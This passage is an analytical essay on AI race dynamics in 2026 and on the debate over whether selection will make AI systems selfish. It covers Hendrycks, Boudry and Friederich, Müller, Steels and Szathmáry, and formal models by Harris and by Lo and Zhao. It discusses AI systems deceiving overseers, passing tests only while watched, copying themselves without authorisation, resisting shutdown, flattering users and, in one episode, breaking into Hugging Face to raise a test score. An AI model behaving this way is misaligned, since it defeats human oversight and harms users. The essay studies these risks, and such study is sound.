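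Altman had been moving in this direction for some time. In July he said he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI development, and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' statement. The day before Amodei's essay, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers (Slashdot, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development*, 2026).

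Offers like these show that the participants believe they are in a trap, but not which kind. A developer would make the same offer in a prisoner's dilemma as in a coordination game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would then be tempted to carry on in secret. Outside evaluators therefore matter more than statements of agreement.

Agreeing in public also exposed the companies to legal challenge. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs cite the July statement about competitive pressure as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The case was still open in mid-November.

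On 29 September President Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies under which they would police themselves. The accord gave them no protection from such lawsuits, as the Legal 500 column *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) points out.

By December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, asking Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work. OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and began publishing a measure of its own models' progress that it considers commercially sensitive. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

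Some of Amodei's critics think he is still racing. He continues to reject a full stop to AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down at home isn't enough. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that a company that races to the front to set an example draws its rivals into both the race for the lead and the race to set an example. Amodei concedes part of this, saying that his strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

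### Selection or choice

AI developers say that rivals constrain them, and Anthropic has dropped an important promise largely for that reason. Neither fact requires selection among firms. The Price equation separates such selection from changes within firms, and Anthropic's new policy is a change within a firm because the same company changed its own behaviour.

The record of 2026 is too mixed to rank the developers by how careful they were, so we can't tell whether selection was at work too. Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment but held back Mythos. OpenAI had the worst known incident and then stopped training twice. Selection also requires lasting differences between developers, and one that pauses for 11 days and then resumes may not differ from its rivals for long.

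Even a perfect ranking would prove little with so few companies. Among four developers, the least careful would also be the fastest-growing by chance 25% of the time. Growth also depends on other things, such as model quality and access to chips, and two years is a short time for one company to replace another. Everything described so far can result from managers watching their rivals and adjusting their plans, as the players do in most models of the race.

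One episode does look like selection on a small scale, with a customer turning from a developer that insisted on a restriction to others that might not. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to refuse those uses too.

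## The case that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, and the reply that they are domesticated

When the Pentagon turned away from Anthropic, it also rejected the company's AI systems. Customers make smaller choices of this kind all the time, and developers copy and build on the systems that customers prefer. Hendrycks thinks such choices could eventually produce AI systems that work against people, even if no developer wants them to.

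### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions. They differ from each other, new versions resemble old ones, and some spread more widely than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's control over which systems get kept and copied, so natural selection may come to shape AI more than anyone's intentions do.
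3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, by which he means a pattern of behaviour that requires no feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. The paper counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI, because people then have less control over the result. Such a system might be doing exactly what its users asked. Hendrycks's lecture slides divide selfishness into egoism and nepotism, so a system that promotes others like itself is also selfish.

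Hendrycks illustrates the second premise with two invented stories. In the optimistic one, a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough that nobody bothers to develop a rival. The laboratory's intentions then shape most of the AI in the world. He considers this highly improbable.

In the story he finds more realistic, many companies adapt AI agents to their own purposes. At first, people check the agents' work carefully. After months without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money and the companies drop them. They give the agents vaguer instructions, then access to bank accounts, and then the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose to their competitors. Once AI systems develop their own successors, people have little say in what the next generation inherits.

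For the third premise, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has extra options, which may give it an advantage even if it rarely uses them. Suppose breaking the law would gain a company $10,000, and the fine is $500,000. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, the agent gains $5,000 on average. If the chance is 3%, it loses $5,000. An agent that can tell such cases apart will do better than one that always obeys, unless enforcement is good enough to remove the profitable cases.

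He expects the same logic to favour agents that deceive people, acquire power and avoid being switched off, since an agent can't achieve its goals if it isn't running. Some might become so embedded in power grids or financial systems that removing them would be too disruptive. This could happen fast, because the amount of evolutionary change depends on the number of generations, and millions or billions of AI generations might pass in a human lifetime.

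Selection can also favour cooperation, as it does among the cells of a body, but Hendrycks doesn't expect the mechanisms that usually favour it to protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking. One of these mechanisms is kinship. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping more readily when the helper and recipient are closely related. Two copies of the same AI system are as closely related as clones, but neither is related to its user. Selection through kinship could therefore lead copies to help each other, perhaps at the user's expense, which Hendrycks describes as nepotism.

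Reciprocity requires each side to have something the other wants. A system that does everything better than a person may gain little from that person's help, and a worker it has replaced has little left to withhold. But this argument is convincing only once people have lost control. While people own the computers and decide which systems to run, they can reward a helpful system by copying it and punish a harmful one by deleting it. So the claim that reciprocity won't protect people depends on the second premise.

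### More and less Darwinian processes

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that these are only minimum conditions, and that processes which meet them can produce very different things.

They use Godfrey-Smith's 2009 framework of Darwinian spaces, which compares evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck. Some populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Others are marginal, like empires, which grow at different rates but don't obviously reproduce. Most computer viruses are marginal too, because they multiply but don't mutate.

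On Boudry and Friederich's account, AI development differs from the clear cases in several ways:

| | Clear Darwinian cases | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Where variation comes from | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often deliberate changes, including complete redesigns |
| Who passes on traits | One or two parents | Many earlier systems, including rivals' |
| How copying errors matter | They supply new variation | Their role is unclear |
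| What decides success | Survival and reproduction, with nobody choosing | Choices by people who can partly foresee the results |

Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when developers borrow ideas freely from each other. But borrowing doesn't make evolution slower or safer. Bacteria also take genes from their neighbours, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. According to Stuff, three researchers whose paper began the 2026 exchange described below suggest that an AI could do something similar by predicting which abilities it needs to survive and then finding code that provides them. A population can become more dangerous as it moves away from the clear Darwinian cases.

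It is also unclear what would be evolving. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen (2025) criticises researchers' use of biological language because it encourages people to imagine AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals. The writer Eric Drexler, quoted in Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*, argues that developers select parameters, designs and training methods, and that a single AI service may call up dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting individual whose survival is at stake.

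This doesn't rule out selection, which can act on parts of organisms as well as whole organisms. The abnormal particles in Lewontin's mould spread without being organisms. But it makes the third premise harder to apply. If a training method spreads because it produces useful models, we can't infer from its spread whether those models will try to preserve themselves.

### The comparison with domesticated animals

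Boudry and Friederich consider the last row of the table the most important. They compare AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from having puppies. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced nearly the opposite of selfishness.

Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection. Boudry and Friederich accept that this difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs. But it greatly affects what selection produces, as Darwin recognised when he wrote that people select for their own good, while nature selects for the good of the organism.

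Hendrycks's argument therefore uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first premise establishes it in a broad sense that includes dog breeding. The third premise is plausible only in a narrower sense, where nobody controls reproduction and the traits that spread are those that help their carriers spread. Only the second premise can connect the two senses, so the dispute depends on it. The comparison with dogs fails if competition really takes the choice of which traits spread away from people; otherwise, whether AI systems become selfish depends on what people choose.

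Boudry and Friederich say that people have so far kept control over which AI systems get made. OpenAI built GPT-5 after GPT-4 and decided when to release it. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom they quote, expects selection to favour usefulness. He thinks a system that didn't do what people want would soon disappear, and one that served them slightly better would multiply.

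An AI system that is useful to its owner can still harm others. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this and warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". An army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible, just as some people have bred dogs to be vicious. Such systems would be fully domesticated, because people would decide which ones to copy.

The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". For Boudry and Friederich, an AI agent is selfish if it aims at its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, regardless of what its designers want. Hendrycks would call an agent selfish if it breaks the law when it won't get caught. But such an agent may not aim at its own survival, and its owner may have chosen it because it makes money, so Boudry and Friederich would call it domesticated.

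Their reply therefore counters the claim that AI systems will develop an animal's drive to survive and dominate, but it is weaker against the claim that competition will spread AI systems that harm people. A market full of profitable lawbreaking agents would be an evolutionary trap even if every agent let its owner switch it off.

### Can a market be a breeder?

No single breeder controls what a market produces, so companies might together create dangerous AI even if none of them intends to. Boudry and Friederich answer with examples of technologies that became safer under competition. Airlines compete on their safety records, and passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources, although early critics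 predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

These examples show that competition needn't erode safety, but they don't show that it will improve AI. A passenger who chooses a careless airline risks her own life, so selection favours safe airlines. A company that buys a ruthless AI agent may pass most of the risk to its customers, rivals or the public. The same problem arose with the self-driving cars that people approved of but were less likely to buy. Nuclear accidents do threaten outsiders, but strict regulators oversee that industry.

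Boudry and Friederich mention two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate. One is its range of uses. A nuclear inspector can check for well-understood reactor failures, such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI might cause harm. The other is that engineers don't understand the inside of an AI system the way they understand an aeroplane.

They don't think either problem would make AI systems selfish. A general-purpose system will face many different tests and rules, all set by people with some foresight. Breeders also managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although their experiments sometimes went wrong and produced, for example, poisonous new varieties of potato.

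Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, varying, and competing for computing time and money, then after many generations they might well seek dominance and resist being switched off. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

They add that even feral systems might not evolve blindly, because highly intelligent systems could plan their own improvements and might not want to leave their future to natural selection. But planning by each competitor doesn't end the competition between them, so intelligent systems would escape the trap only if they could also coordinate. Alexander's fish farmers can all see what is happening to the lake, but that doesn't help them while each has to keep up with the others.

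### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had introduced the idea of major evolutionary transitions. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules or deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

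Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which systems get copied. In an ecosystem scenario, human control over copying has eroded, and open competition determines which systems spread. This distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's between domesticated and feral AI, and like them, Müller and colleagues think the breeder scenario is less dangerous.

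Both kinds of evolution already exist in computing. Since the 1960s, programmers have bred solutions to problems with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidates, keep the best by some chosen measure, and vary those to produce the next round. In the Tierra program, by contrast, pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and nobody sets a measure of success. Parasites evolved there, and so did parasites of parasites. Tierra's programs run in a closed environment, so they show what unsupervised digital selection can produce, but not that it has begun anywhere else.

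Müller and colleagues argue that some current research is moving closer to an ecosystem. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to create altered versions, and tests them. The agents' improved coding skills then help to produce further improvements. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that researchers choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents are used to produce new versions. He is right that this makes it a breeder scenario, although the researchers now let the program generate much of the variation and keep control of the measure of success.

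Boudry's essay also appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and PNAS later published a condensed version as a letter, "Domesticated, not feral". In it he had to deal with a harder case than the Darwin Gödel Machine, that of models whose published parameters anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues say this looks more like ecology than animal husbandry, because no single breeder is in charge. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals for whatever helps them attack.

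Boudry answers that domestication rarely had a single breeder. Thousands of people created medieval crops and dog breeds, often without meaning to. He argues that AI systems shaped by so many different tastes are more likely to diverge than to converge on one dominant, selfish type. If some users breed harmful systems, the harm still comes from human intentions, as it does when tobacco companies make cigarettes more addictive.

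Different tastes protect people only against traits that buyers disagree about. Dog buyers want different sizes, but most companies want agents that earn them more money. If breaking rules or misleading customers is profitable in many industries, buyers with different preferences could all select for agents that do it. Boudry's tobacco example shows how this might happen. Cigarettes are not feral, yet companies competing to sell them spread a harmful product very successfully.

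### Whether breeding for intelligence weakens control

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with livestock is falsely reassuring. When farmers breed cows for better milk, the cows don't become better at escaping. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is also what allows humans to control other species. The more developers succeed, the smaller the human advantage over AI becomes.

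Boudry replies that programmers have been making chess computers stronger for decades, and that the machines now far surpass every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for dominance doesn't come with intelligence. Either someone has to program that desire, or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

The chess example shows that great ability at a task doesn't bring a desire for power. It shows less about control, because a chess program can only choose moves, while a system that finds security flaws has an ability that could help it escape. Escaping control takes both the ability to escape and some reason to do so. Müller and colleagues mostly discuss the ability, while Boudry discusses the reason.

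An AI system needn't desire dominance to act against people's interests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did it to score higher on a test. One reader, commenting on Boudry's second essay, cited the attack as proof that an AI can do harm without malice, simply by being good at pursuing a goal. The attack supports the worry about controlling AI, but it isn't evidence of evolution. It fits better with instrumental convergence, the idea that power and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so capable systems may seek them even without natural selection. Boudry thinks that argument is weak. If he is wrong about it, AI could be dangerous even if he is right about natural selection.

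Breeders can also select for controllability. Boudry cites an analysis by Will Rinehart, who found that newer models do better on alignment tests and that competition gives companies a reason to build better alignment tools. If the tests do measure alignment, domestication would be working as intended.

### What tests can miss

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) doubt that breeders can keep AI systems domesticated. As the systems grow more complex, nobody will understand how they work inside, so breeders will have to judge them by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour. Behavioural tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the problem worse.

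Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If customers use the system a billion times, they should expect about a thousand failures. Even three million tests might not reveal the failure if it occurs only in circumstances that the tests don't reproduce.

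Boudry grants that selection by outward behaviour carries some risk, but points out that all domestication worked this way until recently. Dog breeders knew nothing about the genes behind the traits they chose. But a fault in an AI system can do harm on a larger scale. A dog that unexpectedly turns vicious can attack only the people near it, while developers can run the same AI system in millions of places at once, and every copy would share any hidden fault.

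Testing is harder still if a system behaves well only while someone is watching. Boudry and Friederich considered this possibility in their original paper and suggested that it makes Hendrycks's argument circular, since a system would hide its selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish. For the process to be Darwinian, they say, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

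They are right that somebody has to explain where the selfishness comes from. But the first selfish system might arise by accident, as mutations do, and tests would then affect which systems survive. Suppose that 10 systems in 1,000 would harm their users when unobserved, and 9 of those 10 also do so during tests. If the developer discards those 9, the harmful share falls from 1% to about 0.1%. But the remaining harmful system is the one the tests can't detect, and if it also does better in the market than honest systems, the harmful share will grow again.

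Müller and colleagues say that today's models already show deception, and that it gives AI systems leverage over people. Boudry thinks this deception is only apparent. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of lies, and a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue that story, just as it will declare its love in a romance. In biology, a deceptive trait spreads because the deceiver benefits. Boudry sees no such benefit here, because a language model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

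That last claim is too strong. Boudry himself says that commercial and political pressure has made AI systems sycophantic. If users prefer a system that flatters them, and its developer trains the next version to keep those users, the habit of telling people pleasant falsehoods spreads because it works. The developer may later notice and train against it, as Boudry says laboratories invariably do. Whether the flattery survives will then depend on how easily developers can detect it and how much money it makes. It can mislead users even though the model has no real intention to deceive them.

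### How near unsupervised copying is

An ecosystem scenario requires AI systems that can reproduce without human permission. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to do so without authorisation. They admit that evolution didn't produce this ability, but they worry that it could allow evolution to begin without human control.

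Copying alone isn't enough. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest asking whether a system could become a lineage, and list five properties to look for:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something varies them, such as fine-tuning or self-modification.
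- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

They warn that some of these are already appearing together. One recent system can rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. That gives it persistence and variation, but selection could build on the changes only if the run left copies that competed with each other.

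The list is more useful than a choice between "domesticated" and "feral", because a system could have four of the properties and lack only the fifth. It also helps describe the Hugging Face attack, which was a serious loss of control over what AI systems did. The agents had reached the outside world, but OpenAI still decided what would come next, and there was no sign of a lasting loss of control over which systems had successors.

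Müller and colleagues asked in their paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has been domesticated for its whole history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people had known the routes by which new diseases reach humans and could have restricted them in time. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

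Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He also accepts one of the most worrying points in the original paper, that an imperfect attempt to eradicate them would favour those best at evading it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But he expects an arms race without a final winner. Computer viruses have been around for decades and have never caused a true catastrophe, because defenders keep catching up. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have obedient AI systems to help them hunt the feral ones.

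Boudry and Friederich themselves say that most computer viruses don't mutate, so hackers have to design the improvements. The long stalemate between hackers and defenders is therefore evidence of how defenders cope with human attackers, but much weaker evidence of how they would cope with software that evolves. The argument from parasites suffers from survivorship bias, as in Rönn's example of the returning bombers, because the hosts we can still study are the ones that survived. Boudry also notes an exception, that our ancestors hunted several large animals to extinction, and he relies on the domesticated AI systems to prevent a similar mismatch.

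Escaped AI systems might keep some of the docility bred into them, at least for a while. A reader of Boudry's first essay pointed out that feral dogs aren't wolves. They still wag their tails, and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. How long the docility of AI systems lasted would depend on how quickly the systems changed and whether docile ones left fewer copies. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be very short, which would allow rapid change.

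### What the precautionary principle permits

Since nobody knows how close an ecosystem scenario is, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle. They quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could cause human society to collapse, they say the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They are alarmed that their intuitions about this agree with Hendrycks's.

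Boudry replies that caution can also do harm. Opposition to nuclear power kept people burning coal and other fossil fuels, whose pollution killed tens of thousands. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. In both cases, he argues, people considered the dangers of a new technology but ignored those of doing without it.

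Boudry allows that catastrophes may be different. Even Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts something like it where the harm would be irreversible and truly terrible. But Boudry thinks machine learning experts may not be the right people to judge whether AI systems will have goals of their own, since that is partly a question for biologists and psychologists. This objection has less force against Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists. A better reason to discount their agreement with Hendrycks is that Müller and colleagues draw on his argument.

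The rule they propose is also stricter than the one they quote. The Rio Declaration calls for *cost-effective* measures, which requires some comparison of costs and benefits. Their rule is to plan for the worst outcome that any expert takes seriously, without that comparison, so it could justify almost any restriction if even one expert seriously feared a bad enough outcome.

The difference hardly matters for the most obvious measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which Boudry and Müller and colleagues all support. Such a ban would be a small burden if few people have a good use for these agents, so it could pass the Rio test even if the danger is remote. But Müller and colleagues also want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports. Applying that control to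 models that anyone can now download and adapt would be a much greater burden, and to justify it they would need some estimate of how likely an ecosystem scenario is.

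## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Hendrycks and his critics argued almost entirely in words. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a Marginal Revolution post published in April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared. Cowen pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had reached such an extreme conclusion without one.

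Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He thought the main question was how much ruthlessness people would choose. Some buyers might want ruthless agents, but he doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires a research assistant. He also wanted the model to let people tie an AI system's rewards to its results, as employers do through what economists call principal-agent contracts. In the standard theory, the right contract gets full effort from an agent that doesn't mind risk, while an agent that dislikes risk shirks somewhat but still does a fair amount of work. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would then work against shirking.

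Two mathematical models from 2026 partly describe selection among AI systems. In one, AI systems design their successors and people decide which ones to run. In the other, people help the systems that have served them.

### Programs that design their successors

Harris represents AI evolution as a branching tree of programs. Each program designs successors, which design successors of their own, and no program ever comes up twice. (The number of different programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.) Two quantities determine what happens:

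- The design probability Q(n, m) is the chance that program m, if it produces a successor at all, produces program n. People can't control this, because it follows from how m works.
- The fitness f(m) is the amount of computing that people allocate to m's successors.

The amount of program n in the next generation is the sum, over all programs m, of

Q(n, m) × f(m) × (amount of m now)

People therefore control fitness completely, but they can only choose among the successors that programs happen to design.

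Fitness need not rise from one generation to the next. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, so that the tree is a single branch, and fitness halves in every generation, from 2 to 1 to 0.5 and so on. Selection can't stop the decline because only one kind of program exists at a time, which makes the selection term in the Price equation zero. Harris grants that a program would seem unlikely to keep designing worse successors, but adds that a temporary decline might be a step towards later success.

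A program's long-run success depends on how good its descendants are at designing descendants. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the s-th root of the total descendants that one unit of a program has after s generations. As s grows, this root usually settles at the family's average growth factor per generation. If one family has a higher exponent than the rest of the population, it takes over.

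A small invented tree of programs shows how this can differ from immediate fitness. The root program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design program A or program B. A is better at whatever people reward and has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of only 1, but it is better at designing successors, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. By the second generation, A's family makes up 75% of the population. But A's family has an exponent of 1 and B's family has an exponent of 2, so B's family eventually takes over.

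Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest". A type with fewer offspring can outlast a fitter one if its mutants also tend to survive, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

### Keeping the best designs

In the invented tree, the best program ever designed disappears after one generation. Harris shows that a condition he calls η-locking prevents such losses. Under this condition, every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which is as fit as the original and produces only more locked copies. Developers could do something similar by keeping every old version in use and never letting it redesign itself.

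If η is 10% in the invented tree, a tenth of A's successors are locked copies with a fitness of 3. The number of locked copies triples each generation, while B's family doubles.

| Generation | B's family, no locking | Mean fitness, no locking | A's locked copies, with locking | Mean fitness, with locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 0% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.25 | 7% | 1.36 |
| 5 | 73% | 1.73 | 44% | 2.28 |
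| 10 | 99% | 1.99 | 89% | 2.89 |
| 20 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% | 3.00 |

Mean fitness now approaches 3, the highest value that any program in the tree reaches. The general proof is similar. It starts from a target slightly below the highest reachable fitness. Locked copies above the target multiply by more than the target in every generation and lose nothing to bad design. The rest of the population can't keep up, because programs below the target grow too slowly and unlocked programs above it lose at least a fraction η of their successors to the locked group each generation.

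The proof requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, a new program could be so successful that it far outnumbered all the older locked copies, even if most of its own successors were useless. This could happen repeatedly, so a large share of the population might be useless at any time.

A weaker condition guarantees much less. If each program had only a 10% chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, and the best program in the tree had a fitness of 3, the theory would guarantee a long-run growth factor of only 0.3. A population with that growth factor would shrink by 70% each generation.

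### Capability, deception and rare disasters

Locking preserves whatever people reward, which may not be what they want. Suppose two traits add to a program's fitness. One is real capability, and the other is skill at deceiving the people who decide which programs to run. Harris assumes that the two contributions simply add up, and that being deceptive makes a program neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Say that capability can contribute at most 2 and deception at most 0.1. Selection then favours both, for the following reasons:

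1. The traits vary independently, so programs can combine the best of each. The highest reachable fitness is therefore 2.1.
2. With locking, mean fitness approaches 2.1.
3. Mean fitness is the average contribution from capability plus the average contribution from deception. Capability can't contribute more than 2, so the average contribution from deception must approach 0.1.

Deception spreads in this model even though it adds only a twentieth as much to growth as capability does. Among equally capable programs, the deceptive ones grow 5% faster than the honest ones, so they would go from 1% of the population to half in about 94 generations.

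The argument depends heavily on the traits being independent. If the effort of deceiving people reduced capability's contribution by 0.2, the fittest program would be honest. Auditors could also make selection favour honesty if they caught enough deceivers that deception lowered fitness on average.

Harris suggests that people allocate computing power using objective tests rather than their own judgment. A program would then gain nothing by deceiving people. But he acknowledges that programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. The Hugging Face attack shows that chasing a test score can be dangerous too.

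High fitness can also go along with great harm. In Harris's model, a program's fitness only partly predicts its utility, meaning its benefit to people. If the average utility of programs changes smoothly with their fitness and never falls below some minimum, the population's expected utility settles at the average for programs with the highest fitness. Without a minimum, this can fail, because even a vanishing share of harmful programs may do unlimited damage. For example, if the share of harmful programs halves in each generation but the harm each one does triples, total harm grows by half every generation even though harmful programs become rarer. In Harris's own example, any program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity, so one such program outweighs all the good ones.

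### Alignment as insurance

In Harris's model, people's rules for allocating computing never change. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models people and AI systems that affect each other. The paper starts from a 2011 model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo, in which every member of a population chooses between two actions and passes on its probability of choosing each.

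*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains the basic idea with copies of an AI agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. All copies face the same conditions, and only those that take the rewarded action leave successors.

A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of success, at 80%. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. If each successful copy leaves two successors, this lineage grows by about 21% per generation on average. A lineage split equally between the two actions wouldn't grow.

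Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning to AI systems. An aligned copy devotes a fraction c of its resources to serving people, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to multiply. Both terms describe only a system's behaviour, whatever its goals may be. In a normal cycle of training and deployment, a self-directed copy leaves m successors and an aligned copy leaves m(1 − c).

In some cycles, with probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in the model weights that all copies share. Each copy then leaves only as many successors as someone restores. The lineage can restore K successors per copy on its own. People restore another H for each copy they choose to help. They help an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. If a is the share of copies that are aligned,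 the lineage's long-run growth rate is

p × log[(1 − s)H + K + (2s − 1)aH] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − ca)]

The lineage grows if this is positive, and selection favours the value of *a* that makes it largest. Alignment lowers growth in normal cycles but raises it after a failure, much as insurance costs money every year and pays out after a fire.

Suppose a failure happens in 2% of cycles, the service takes 10% of an aligned copy's resources, people never make mistakes, and the lineage can't restore itself. Selection then favours a lineage with 20% aligned copies. A lineage with no aligned copies would die out at the first failure, while one with only aligned copies would lose a tenth of its growth in the 98% of cycles without a failure, and the extra protection wouldn't make up for that loss.

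### How accurate the help must be

In this model, help that people give to all AI systems equally produces no alignment, however much the systems depend on it. A lineage that serves people may make them richer and better at repairing data centres, but its rivals get the same repairs without having to serve people, which is the same trap as in Alexander's lake example.

We can work out how accurate people must be by starting with a fully self-directed lineage and making a tiny share ε of its copies aligned. After a failure, the lineage used to have (1 − s)H + K successors per copy, and it now has an extra ε(2s − 1)H. In normal cycles, it loses a fraction εc. The change therefore raises long-run growth if

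p(2s − 1) / (1 − s + K/H) > (1 − p)c

With the same 2% and 10% as before and no self-restoration, s has to be above 85.5%. At 85%, people are right more than five times as often as they are wrong, yet selection favours no alignment at all. Self-directed copies get enough help by mistake that paying for the service isn't worthwhile. The share of aligned copies that selection favours depends on both accuracy and self-restoration:

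| Accuracy (s) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration a tenth of human help | Self-restoration a fifth of human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once a lineage can restore slightly more than a fifth as much as people can (K/H above 0.204), even perfect accuracy is not enough. Failures are rare here, so the insurance is worth little to a lineage that has some protection of its own.

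Rewards in normal cycles can achieve far more. Suppose people give the copies they choose to help a bonus of B times the normal number of successors, with the same accuracy as before. An aligned copy gains (2s − 1)B more from this, on average, than a self-directed one. Selection favours full alignment if

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness. At 90% accuracy, a 12.5% bonus is enough to make every copy aligned, and a 5% bonus raises the aligned share from 8% to 21%. At 50% accuracy, no bonus makes a difference.

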